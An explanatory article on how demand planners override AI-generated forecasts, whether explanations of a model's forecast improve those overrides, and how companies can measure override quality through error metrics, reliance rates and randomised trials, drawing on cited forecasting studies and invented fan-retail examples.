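# Explaining AI demand forecasts to planners who can override them

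## Forecasts, overrides and what an explanation is meant to add

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will buy over a coming period. Retailers, manufacturers and distributors use it to decide how much to order, make and move. A computer usually produces the first estimate. In many companies, an employee called a demand planner then reviews it and may change it before the company commits money to stock.

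Planners often cannot see how a machine-learning system arrived at its forecast. Researchers have developed many techniques for explaining such forecasts, and a common argument for using them in planning is that a person who understands a forecast will better judge when to change it. This argument combines several claims, some of which could be false even if others are true.

### The planning cycle

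The cycle starts with the sales history of each product at each location and, depending on the system, data on prices, holidays, promotions or weather. A model turns these into a baseline forecast, for instance the number of units of one product that one warehouse will need next week. The planner accepts the baseline or overrides it with another figure. Forecasting researchers usually call an override a "judgmental adjustment". The company bases its purchase orders, production schedules and stock transfers on the final figure. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) describes this pairing of a computer forecast with a planner's adjustment as the most common approach in supply-chain companies.

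Some planners change far more forecasts than others. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. Staff at a food manufacturer changed 91% of theirs. The four forecasters at a national retailer changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week. A pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 review meetings. If every forecast came with an explanation, reading it would take some of the time planners now have for reviewing forecasts.

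Language models have recently entered the cycle at two points. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language-model agent itself revises the baseline, within set limits and with evidence for each change. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes planners who ask a language-model tool why the new demand plan differs from the old one. They get the changes and their causes in minutes, instead of the week or so this analysis used to take, but this does not establish that they then made better changes to the plan.

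In an invented example, a retailer buys desk fans at £12, sells them at £20 and clears any left at the end of the week for £7. A missed sale therefore costs £8 in lost margin, and an unsold fan costs £5. The baseline forecast for one warehouse is 1,000 fans, and the retailer orders that many. If customers want 1,200, the retailer misses 200 sales and loses £1,600, and perhaps some of those customers for good. If they want only 800, it has 200 fans left over and loses £1,000.

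Suppose the planner raises the figure to 1,150. If demand is 1,200, her override cuts the loss from £1,600 to £400. If demand is 950, it raises the loss from £250 to £1,000.

Because the two costs differ, the best order can be higher or lower than the most likely demand. Forecasters at the retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied would raise a forecast, say from 500 units to 550, so that the stock covered all but extreme demand, and they still called the result a forecast. Anyone who measures the accuracy of that figure as a forecast will count a deliberate stocking decision as a forecasting error.

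### Private information and the broken leg

The best reason to override a model is that the planner knows something the model has no data on. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) gives the standard example, which comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema. Anyone who hears that the person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction, however accurate the model is on average. Feddersen's equivalents in demand forecasting are a supply shortage, a planned promotion or a recent change of trend.

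Private information here means anything the planner knows that helps predict demand and that the model does not use. A promotion that the whole sales department knows about still counts if nobody has fed the promotion calendar to the model. In the fan example, the planner might know that a rival shop near the warehouse's main customers is about to close.

The broken leg is an unusually easy case, because the fact is certain and its effect is total. The planner who knows about the rival shop still has to guess whether its closure will lead to 50 extra fan sales or 400. Much of the information that reaches planners is also less reliable than news of a broken leg. Feddersen describes an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues in which participants kept acting on rumours that gave only the direction of a change in demand and were right 62.5% of the time.

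An override is appropriate if the information available at the time gave good reason to expect that it would reduce error or cost, regardless of the outcome. If the planner raises the fan order on good evidence and an unexpectedly cold week follows, the override was still appropriate.

### How overrides go wrong

Sales figures move at random, and people readily find a cause for every movement. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of forecasters who attribute a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, and then explain why the same customers didn't stock up the year before. OTexts' *4.7 Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, advises against any override meant to correct for a pattern the model supposedly missed, because forecasters tend to see patterns in noise.

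Optimism is another cause of overrides that make forecasts worse. For example, a planner might raise a forecast from 600 units to 650, and then only 580 sell. Fildes and Goodwin found many changes in the wrong direction, most of them upward, and thought misplaced optimism was the most likely explanation.

Forecasters also pick up enthusiasm for a campaign from sales and marketing staff. Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters made some very small changes to forecasts to show that they were still doing their job.

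Planners may also distrust the model. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to follow an algorithm that outperforms them, especially after they have seen it err. According to *16 Human judgment*, a chapter of a demand forecasting textbook, people tend to forgive a human expert for the same kind of error.

Good and bad overrides can look the same. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants could change the stock orders that a language model recommended, and their changes were often largest just after demand had jumped. The paper interprets these changes as responses to information that the model had not fully accounted for, and participants did improve on the recommendations overall. If the jumps had been only noise, the same behaviour would have made the orders worse.

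### Over-reliance, under-reliance and double counting

A planner over-relies on a model when she follows a forecast she should have changed and under-relies on it when she changes one she should have followed, and the same person can easily do both. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* traces both errors to the habit of averaging one's own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions every time.

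Suppose the fan planner always enters the midpoint between her own estimate and the model's forecast. One week the model forecasts demand of 1,000, but she knows about the rival's closure and has good reason to expect 1,400. She enters 1,200, which is too close to the model's figure. The next week the model again forecasts 1,000, and she has only a hunch that demand will be 1,100. She enters 1,050, though she had no reason to change the forecast. Researchers use the term "weight on advice" for how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the model's, as a share of the gap between the two. A weight of 0 means ignoring the model and 1 means adopting its number. Hers is 0.5 in both weeks, but it should have been near 0 in the first week and 1 in the second.

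Double counting is a different mistake, which a planner can make even when her information is accurate. Suppose the model does have the promotion calendar. It predicts 800 fans for a normal week and adds 200 for the promotion, for a baseline of 1,000. The planner sees the promotion in her diary, knows that promotions lift fan sales by a quarter, and enters 1,250. Demand turns out to be 1,000, so the retailer has 250 unsold fans and loses £1,250. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, a 2024 paper on forecasting models that people can read, cites earlier research in which overrides for promotions helped particularly when the model did not already account for the promotions.

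It can be hard to tell whether a forecast already reflects the information behind an override. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal give an example in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*. A forecaster knows that promotions in a product group raise sales by 50% on average. She hears that a celebrity will front the next campaign, so she estimates an 80% increase. But some of the past promotions may have had celebrities too, in which case the 50% average already includes part of the effect.

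Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a general account of the problem. They define the value of a piece of information, *v*, as the most that it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if she used it perfectly. With *H* for what the person knows and *A* for the AI's signal, the most that the AI can add is

*v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

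They subtract from this added value a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the person decides worse with the AI than without it. They study one such error, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence although both draw on some of the same facts. The AI still helps a person who makes this error when the overlap is small, but a weak AI makes her decisions worse when the overlap is moderate.

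When a planner reviews a baseline forecast, the most that her knowledge can add to the model is *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*), which is zero if the forecast already reflects everything useful that she knows. The result is theoretical, and its running example is medical diagnosis, but it implies that a planner most needs to find out how much of her knowledge the forecast already reflects.

### Three ways an explanation could help

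An explanation, in the full sense, is an account of how the model produced its forecast. For the fans, it might break the forecast into 800 for an ordinary week and 200 for the promotion. Such an account could improve overrides in three ways.

An explanation can supply **missing information** by showing the planner what went into the forecast. If promotions are among the inputs, she doesn't adjust for a promotion again. If the model has no data on rival shops, she adjusts for a rival's closure. This directly addresses double counting, and a list of the model's inputs might be enough, even without an explanation of how the model combines them.

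A breakdown of the forecast can help a planner find a mistake in the calculation. Suppose it attributes 150 of the 1,000 fans to high sales in the same week last year. The planner remembers that a hotel chain made a single bulk purchase that week, so she subtracts the 150. Feddersen argues that people who can follow an algorithm's steps can intervene more precisely when its output conflicts with what they know. But the planner has to tell a mistaken contribution from one that merely surprises her, and people who read patterns into noise will see mistakes that are not there. She succeeds here because she has private information about the hotel chain's purchase, without which the 150 fans would look like ordinary seasonal demand.

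A forecast of 1,000 for a fan with six weeks of sales history deserves less confidence than the same forecast for a fan with six years of history. A planner with moderately good information should adjust the first forecast more than the second. She could judge how reliable each forecast is from a range around it or from the model's past errors, without understanding the calculation. Whether this information counts as an explanation depends partly on how the term is defined.

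An explanation may do no more than persuade the planner. A forecast that comes with reasons seems more sensible, so the planner changes it less often, whether or not it is right. Amin and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations did not appear to reduce over-reliance on AI and in some studies increased it. However, Feddersen notes that users may lose trust in an algorithm if it turns out to look too simple.

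Persuasion is hard to detect because it can improve average accuracy. Feddersen, for example, expected transparency to raise planners' trust and so shrink their adjustments. Since most adjustments made without extra information make forecasts worse, he expected the final forecasts to improve. That improvement would not require planners to get any better at telling a good override from a bad one.

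In an invented example, a planner makes 100 overrides a month. Twenty rest on real private information, and each removes 50 units of error. The other 80 have little basis, and each adds 20 units, so her overrides add a net 600 units of error. If an explanation merely persuades her to drop half of each kind, she adds a net 300 units. If it helps her keep all 20 good overrides and drop half of the bad ones, she removes a net 200 units. A manager who looks only at average error would see an improvement in both cases, even though in the first the planner has also dropped half of her useful overrides.

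### Three claims and what would refute them

*Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) comes close to claiming that good overrides require explanation. It states that where people base decisions on a model's output, "enough information regarding the models' rationale for such a forecast must be provided", so that the user can judge whether the forecast is sound and decide responsibly. A company might accept this as a principle of accountability even if explanations did not improve accuracy, and no experiment on forecast error could settle whether the principle is right.

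The claim that planners need explanations to override forecasts well can be tested. It would be false if planners who didn't see how the model calculated its forecasts chose which ones to change just as well as planners who did. The broken-leg example already counts against the strict form of the claim, because a person only needs to know that the model has no data on legs. A defender could still argue that planners need explanations to catch mistakes in the calculation itself. A fair test of that narrower claim would have to include forecasts with such mistakes.

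Even without data, there is reason to doubt that explaining a forecast is enough to make planners override it well. A planner under pressure from the sales team may understand the model perfectly and raise the forecast anyway. The claim that explanation is enough would be false if planners received an accurate explanation, understood it and still overrode badly. Researchers have to check the understanding separately, for example by asking planners to predict how the forecast would change if an input changed. Otherwise a defender of the claim can blame every failure on a poor explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes what an explanation could be worth to someone who used it ideally from its "behavioral value", the difference in people's actual accuracy with and without it. A wide gap between the two would be evidence that explanation is not enough.

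**Some kinds of explanation help.** This is the most modest claim and the hardest to refute, since someone can always propose another kind. Testing it requires specifying a particular explanation, a task and an alternative to compare the explanation with. An experiment would count against that specific version if it were large enough to detect a useful difference and planners with the explanation were no better at choosing which forecasts to change, or by how much, than planners without it. Only a run of such results across the main kinds of explanation would count against the general claim.

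Evidence that an explanation helps planners has to rule out the possibility that it merely persuades them to accept the forecast, and a fall in the number of overrides cannot do that. The evidence would have to show that planners make fuller use of knowledge the model lacks, and leave the forecast alone when they have nothing to add.

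## How to tell whether overrides and explanations are working

A company can easily count its overrides, but to learn whether planners changed the right forecasts, it has to record what the model predicted and what the planner expected, then compare both with what customers later wanted to buy.

### What to record

In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) says each record needs at least the item, the week, the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual value. A company that forecasts 100 items a week for a year collects 5,200 records. He also includes a naïve forecast, which usually repeats the last period's sales, as a baseline for judging the other forecasts. If the model is no more accurate than this baseline, the company should fix the model before explaining it.

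Those fields are enough to measure whether overrides reduce error. To learn what effect an explanation has, the company also has to log which explanation it showed the planner, her reason for any change and, where possible, the forecast she would have made on her own. She has to enter that forecast before she sees the model's, because afterwards nobody can tell how much the model's forecast influenced hers.

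Asking for that forecast takes time, and forecasters as busy as those at the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied could supply it only for a small random sample. Asking may also change how planners work, since a person who has just committed to a number may defend it. A company that compares two ways of presenting forecasts should therefore ask planners for that forecast under both.

The log has to include the forecasts that planners left alone, because some of them needed changing.

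Actual demand is hard to record because sales can't exceed stock. Suppose the model predicts demand for 1,000 fans, the planner cuts the figure to 800, and all 800 sell. Judged by sales, her forecast was perfect, but customers may have wanted 1,000. The company should mark the weeks when stock ran out and estimate the lost sales. Dropping those weeks instead would mostly remove weeks with high demand.

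### Forecast value added

In an invented example, a planner reviews forecasts for four products. She knows about a promotion on product D that the model has no data on.

| Product | Model | Planner's own first forecast | Final | Actual | Model's error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 140 | 130 | 125 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 200 | 240 | 230 | 205 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 150 | 170 | 150 | 148 | 2 | 2 |
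| D | 80 | 115 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 40 |

Forecast value added is the error of the baseline forecast minus the error of the final forecast. With the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, the calculation is

forecast value added = MAE(baseline) − MAE(final) = 18 − 18 = 0.

On this measure, the planner's average effect is zero because her override of A removed 20 units of error and her override of B added 20. The average doesn't show either effect, or that she dropped a good forecast of her own for D when she saw the model's 80.

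Gilliland reports that the manufacturer Newell Rubbermaid ran into the same limitation and started plotting the spread of forecast value added across items. The spread matters in practice. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, found that overrides typically helped for only slightly more than half of products.

The result also depends on how the company measures error. Companies most often use the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by actual demand before averaging. In the example, the overrides lower MAPE from 14.3% to 12.7%, so they seem to help even though the total error in units is unchanged. The override of B increased the error by as many units as the override of A reduced it, but B sells more, so the increase is a smaller percentage of its demand.

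Percentage errors can also make good overrides look bad. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, studied 412 products of a European supplier of household and personal care goods. The planners' overrides raised MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9%, but reduced error by 10% on the measure that Davydenko and Fildes recommend.

The difference arises because upward overrides tend to add the most error when demand turns out low, and MAPE inflates those errors by dividing them by the low demand. For the same reason, MAPE favors low forecasts. In an example from Davydenko and Fildes, demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest average error in units, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE.

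Their own measure starts with a relative MAE for each product *i*, which is the MAE of the final forecasts divided by the MAE of the baseline forecasts:

*r*ᵢ = MAEᵢ(final) / MAEᵢ(baseline).

A value below 1 means that the overrides helped. They then average across products with a geometric mean, weighting each product by its number of forecasts, *n*ᵢ:

average relative MAE = exp( Σ *n*ᵢ ln *r*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ ).

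For the four products the ratios are 0.2, 5, 1 and 1. Their ordinary average is 1.8, which would suggest that the overrides made forecasts 80% worse. The geometric mean is 1, because cutting one error to a fifth and multiplying another by five cancel out. Davydenko and Fildes found that this measure can be biased when a product has very few forecasts, but that the bias was negligible with more than four.

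### Weight on advice and the two reliance rates

Error measures don't reveal how a planner used the model's forecast. Weight on advice does, and its formula is

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (model − initial),

where "initial" is the planner's own first forecast. For product A it is (130 − 140) / (100 − 140) = 0.25. It is also 0.25 for B, and 1 for both C and D. The planner was right to stay close to her own figure on A and wrong to do so on B. She was right to adopt the model's figure on C and wrong on D. Her average weight of 0.625 would be the same if she had made all four choices well, with the weights simply falling on different products.

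*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of the weight that ignores the signs of the two differences. If a planner starts at 120, sees a model forecast of 100 and moves up to 130, this version gives 0.5, the same as if she had moved halfway towards the model. The signed formula gives −0.5 because she moved away from it. Neither version works when the planner and the model start with the same number, and both vary widely when the two numbers are close.

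Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates that take account of who was right. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to the right answer / cases where she was wrong and the AI was right.

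Relative self-reliance covers the reverse:

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her right answer / cases where she was right and the AI was wrong.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

They define the rates for right and wrong answers and note that researchers can extend them to numerical predictions. Forecasts are almost never exactly right, so one way to adapt the rates is to compare whether the model's or the planner's first figure was closer to actual demand. Among products where the model was closer, relative AI reliance is the share where the planner's final figure was nearer to the model's than to her own first figure. Among products where she was closer, relative self-reliance is the share where her final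 figure was nearer to her own first figure. The company excludes products where the two first figures are within a margin it sets in advance, say 5%.

In the example, the model was closer on B and C, and she favored its forecast only on C, so relative AI reliance is 0.5. She was closer on A and D and favored her own figure only on A, so relative self-reliance is also 0.5. The adapted rates lose some detail, such as the fact that her compromise of 130 on A was better than both 100 and 140, so a company should read them alongside the error.

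A company also needs to track both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the features the AI used, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A company that tracked only relative AI reliance would have judged the explanations with examples a success.

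### Why fewer overrides is the wrong target

Suppose the company adds an explanation to the four forecasts. The table below compares the original result with three possible effects. The cost column uses the figures from the fan example, £8 for a missed sale and £5 for an unsold item, and assumes that the company orders exactly the quantity in the final forecast.

| What the planner does | Overrides | Mean error | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Cost |
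|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original overrides of A and B | 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 | £480 |
| Stops all overrides | 0 | 18 | 1 | 0 | £570 |
| Stops only the override of B | 1 | 13 | 1 | 0.5 | £395 |
| Stops the override of B and changes D to 115 | 2 | 4.25 | 1 | 1 | £115 |

The best result has as many overrides as the original. An explanation that stopped all overrides would leave the error at 18 and add £90 to the cost, but a manager who wanted planners to trust the model would see it as a success. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers also often confuse how much people rely on AI with how well they decide.

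Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate the two in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define *R* as the best expected result a rational person could get by choosing, case by case, between her own answer and the AI's. Always using whichever is better on average gives a lower expected result, *R*₀. The difference, Δ = *R* − *R*₀, is the most that choosing case by case can add.

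Next they count how often the real person followed the AI when the two disagreed. *R*ᵐ is the best result anyone could reach while following it exactly that often, and *B* is the result the person actually got. Her shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In hindsight, the planner should have followed the AI on two of the four products. She did follow it on two, so all of her loss is discrimination loss, and a target for the number of overrides would not reduce it.

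Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation would not change the choice of a rational person who already sees the AI's answer and all the data behind it, since it only repeats part of that information. Most planners don't see all the data behind a demand forecast, so they can learn something new from an explanation, for instance that the model has no data on the promotion on D.

### Why one outcome proves little

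The override of B made the forecast worse, but it may still have been appropriate. Suppose a customer had told the planner that there was an 80% chance of an extra order for 30 units, and the order then fell through. Ignoring other variation in demand, leaving the forecast at 200 had an expected error of 0.8 × 30 = 24 units, and raising it to 230 had an expected error of 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, so she was right to raise it. On A, she may have added 30 because the number looked a bit low, and been lucky.

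The two reliance rates have the same weakness because they also judge each choice by its result. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, the gap suggests they followed its advice too little. But when researchers score the same decisions by outcome, they often find most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and call the problem over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead ask what a rational person would have done with the information available at the time.

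Doherty (2024) argues in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* that forecast value added cannot confirm that demand rose for the reason the planner had in mind. However long a company collects data, it can therefore only use the metric to sort overrides into "lucky/unlucky tweaks". The article grew out of a critique on the website of Lokad, a supply-chain software company.

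A single override can reduce the error by luck, and a better forecast doesn't prove the planner was right about why demand moved. Luck averages out over many overrides, so the log needs a reason for each one, written down before the sales come in. Suppose planners made 20 overrides because a customer had said an order was likely, and 16 of them reduced the error. If each override were as likely to hurt as to help, the chance of 16 or more successes would be about six in a thousand. The company would have good grounds to keep making overrides for that reason. It could stop making those marked "market feels strong" if they did no better than chance.

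### Why error and profit can disagree

The original overrides left the mean error at 18, but at the fan prices they cut the cost of missed sales and leftover stock across the four orders from £570 to £480. They replaced a shortage of 25 units on A with a surplus of 25 on B, which cost less at those prices. If a missed sale cost £5 and an unsold item £8, the same overrides would have raised the cost from £366 to £456.

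Davydenko and Fildes accept that a company ultimately cares about how its supply chain performs, and that forecast accuracy is only indirectly linked to this. Companies use accuracy because it is easy to calculate. Doherty takes the indirect link as a reason to abandon forecast value added and look at financial results. But profit also depends on prices, late suppliers and order sizes. If a supplier ships only in cases of 50, the company orders 150 units whether or not a planner raises the forecast from 110 to 140, so the planner's good judgment on that item would not show up in the financial results.

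It makes sense to log the forecast and the order quantity in separate fields so that nobody mistakes a deliberate safety margin for a forecasting error.

### Testing an explanation

A trial that assigns explanations at random can separate their effect from other changes over time. If a company instead switches on explanations in March and compares spring with winter, the results may differ because demand is easier to predict in spring or because planners have gained experience. To run a trial, the company has to decide whether to assign explanations to planners or to products.

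If a trial assigns explanations by planner, each planner sees them for every forecast or for none. This reduces the effective sample size, because each planner's habits affect all of their forecasts. Twelve planners with 500 forecasts each produce 6,000 forecasts. If differences between planners account for 5% of the variation in results, the standard correction divides that total by 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.05, or about 26, leaving the equivalent of about 230 independent forecasts.

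Assigning explanations by product gives the trial many more units and lets each planner serve as her own comparison. But what she learns from one product can spill over to another. If the explanation for fans shows her that the model uses the promotion calendar, her overrides of heaters, which come without an explanation, improve too, and the trial understates the effect of explanations. Spillover can also exaggerate the effect. If reading explanations for half of her products leaves her less time for the rest, her overrides of the rest get worse, and the explanations seem to help more than they do.

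Whether to assign explanations by planner or by product can depend on the kind of explanation. A planner who has seen a list of the model's inputs will still know them when she works on products without the explanation, so the company should assign the list by planner, or by whole team if colleagues talk to each other. A breakdown of a single forecast carries over less to other products, so assigning it by product is more defensible. Even then, products in the same promotion should go into the same group.

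The company should save the model's original forecast for every item in every group, however it assigns the groups. It can then compare each final forecast with the original for the same item and week, so that products with erratic demand don't distort the result. All groups must use the same model. The company should also analyse planners by the group it put them in, whether or not they opened the explanations, because those who open them may simply be more careful.

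A trial that only compares planners who see an explanation with planners who see none can't show whether the explanation helped them understand the forecast or just reassured them. The trial needs a third group, which sees text that looks just as detailed but doesn't help them decide whether to change the number. At least one experiment on forecast overrides has used such a group. For the fans, the real explanation might be that the model uses three years of sales and the promotion calendar and has no data on competitors. The uninformative text might be that the forecast comes from a statistical model that runs every night on the company's servers. This text should still be true, since planners will order real stock after reading it.

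If the real explanation and the other text reduce overrides and error by the same amount, the content of the explanation added nothing. Planners have learned something from the real explanation if only those who read it stop making changes like the one to B and start making changes like the one D needed. They should also answer a few questions about what information the model has more accurately than planners who read the other text.

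Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show why a trial should measure more than accuracy. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations significantly improved accuracy. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. People followed the AI more, and the AI was usually right. Anyone who had followed it every time would have scored 75%, while the best group scored 66.9%.

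The experiment also indicates roughly how large a trial needs to be. With 60 people in each of four groups and 16 decisions per person, it could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of 3.7 percentage points with the four groups pooled into two, and 5.9 points between two single groups. Few companies have 240 planners. A company with a dozen can detect only large effects, so a null result would not prove that explanations are useless.

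The company can learn more from those dozen planners by running an exercise on old data. Everyone forecasts the same products for past weeks whose outcomes they don't remember, using the information they would have had at the time. The company can include many cases like D, which may be rare in any real month, and plant mistakes in some of the model's forecasts. With no shipping deadline, every planner can enter her own forecast before seeing the model's. But there is also no salesperson pressing for a higher number, so planners who override well in the exercise may do worse in their real work.

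## When planners' overrides improve the forecast

Salespeople in real companies press for higher numbers, and several research teams have measured how overrides affected forecasts there. Their studies did not vary how much planners knew about the model's reasoning, but they are still the best guide to which overrides a good explanation would have to encourage and which to prevent.

### Raising and lowering the forecast

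An override in the wrong direction always adds error. One in the right direction reduces error only if demand differs from the model's forecast by more than half the size of the override. If the model forecasts 1,000 fans and the planner enters 1,100, she improves the forecast only if demand exceeds 1,050.

Fildes and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four supply-chain companies, one of them a national retailer. At the other three, overrides lowered MAPE by an average of 3.6 percentage points, according to Fildes and Goodwin. But more than a third of the upward overrides at those three companies were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that accuracy would have improved by 7 points if planners had avoided half of these mistakes, and by more than 20 points if they had made only downward overrides.

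That last figure probably exaggerates the benefit of banning increases, because MAPE favors low forecasts. A ban would also stop planners from raising the forecast after a customer confirms a large order. Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban unrealistic for most companies.

They also sorted the overrides at one typical company into four groups by size. The largest overrides tended to improve accuracy most, while the smallest made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need courage to make a large change, since senior managers will notice if it goes badly wrong, so they make one only when they have reliable information. OTexts advises forecasters to avoid small adjustments. But if large overrides do better because they are based on good information, making an override larger won't in itself make it more accurate. A planner who doubles a weak override to get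 past a minimum size will usually make the forecast worse.

At the retailer, upward overrides raised MAPE from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were partly setting stock levels, so the increase does not measure how well they forecast.

The difference between increases and cuts persists when planners adjust machine-learning forecasts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI provider's system made for a large European retailer in 2019. Each forecast covered one product in one store on one day. Planners frequently made large increases, which were often inaccurate. They made fewer large cuts, and these were generally more accurate. On average, planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy.

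Large increases at this retailer were therefore not necessarily based on good information. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in planners' decisions to adjust. A machine-learning system can easily use data on prices and discounts, so some of these planners may have been adjusting for effects the forecast already included.

*Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes and colleagues, covers a wider range of companies. It uses one method to reanalyse about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Upward overrides were again more likely to do harm, and downward ones typically helped, especially large ones. The results varied enormously between datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite improvements ranging from 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. A company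 cannot safely assume its own planners are near the middle of that range.

The pooled data also offer little support for the main argument for overrides, which is that planners know things the model does not. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters used such information effectively. Forecasters seemed to react to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk about the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an override. A single large error may mean that demand has changed, but it may equally be noise.

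Fildes and colleagues then applied a statistical bias correction to the adjusted forecasts, and accuracy improved. Some of the planners' mistakes were therefore regular enough for a formula to remove, with no explanation to the planners.

### New products and long horizons

In all these datasets, planners chose which forecasts to change. They may have picked the products hardest to forecast, or the ones they knew best, so comparing changed and unchanged forecasts can mislead. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* by deciding at random which products people could work on.

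Revilla and colleagues ran a 50-week experiment at a multinational consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. It covered 1,888 products and a six-step forecasting process, from converting the retailer's data to releasing the final forecast. For 873 products, the system ran alone ("automation"). For 746, the company's forecasters could intervene at two main steps to revise each region's share of demand and the balance between the supplier's forecast and the retailer's ("adjustable automation"). For the other 269, they worked with the system at all six steps ("augmentation"). The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience and did not know about the experimental conditions.

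Revilla and colleagues counted a product as new for its first six months on the market. They estimated the average error, as a percentage of actual demand, for forecasts two weeks and 13 weeks ahead.

| Products and horizon | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
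| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For new products, the forecasters roughly doubled the error both two and 13 weeks ahead when they intervened at all six steps, and made no clear difference when they intervened at two. For established products two weeks ahead, they improved the forecast when they intervened at two steps, but when they intervened at all six, their results were statistically no different from the system's alone. Intervening at all six steps worked best only for established products 13 weeks ahead.

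Revilla and colleagues argue that people mistake noise for a signal when a product has little sales history, and that they pay more attention to the long-run average when forecasting further ahead. Double counting may also have caused some of the harm, because the model already used scheduled promotions as an input and forecasters could adjust for them again. The experiment did not test for this.

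The two-week results are more trustworthy than the 13-week ones. According to the table, the system alone forecast established products less accurately than new ones at 13 weeks, which is odd. Revilla and colleagues' description of the 13-week measure could also mean the ratio of forecast to actual demand, in which case 105% would be nearly perfect. All the figures come from the last week of the experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made demand unusual.

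Research at another large retailer suggests the opposite for new products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a short summary of that work, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little historical data or uncertainty was high. The summary gives no figures, but two experiments on profit also found that people did well with products whose sales were still growing.

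### Two experiments on profit

Both experiments took place in car spare-parts retailing, and two of the researchers worked on both. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes the earlier one. The retailer's merchants, who managed the products, could override a data-driven tool's decisions. On average, their overrides significantly reduced profit. The merchants did better than the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle and worse on mature and declining ones.

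In the later experiment, merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) compared products handled this way with similar products that the algorithm handled alone. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, they report that the merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

Judging by the figures in the later paper's web appendix, a different mix of growing and mature products probably does not explain why the averages have opposite signs. Kesavan and colleagues studied 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in the growth stage. Those products gained most from overrides. Their mean squared error, adjusted for the number of stores, was 2.35 with the merchants' changes and 5.98 without them. But the merchants also raised profit on established products with above-average margins,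 which make up nearly half of the sample, whereas the merchants in the earlier experiment lost money on established products.

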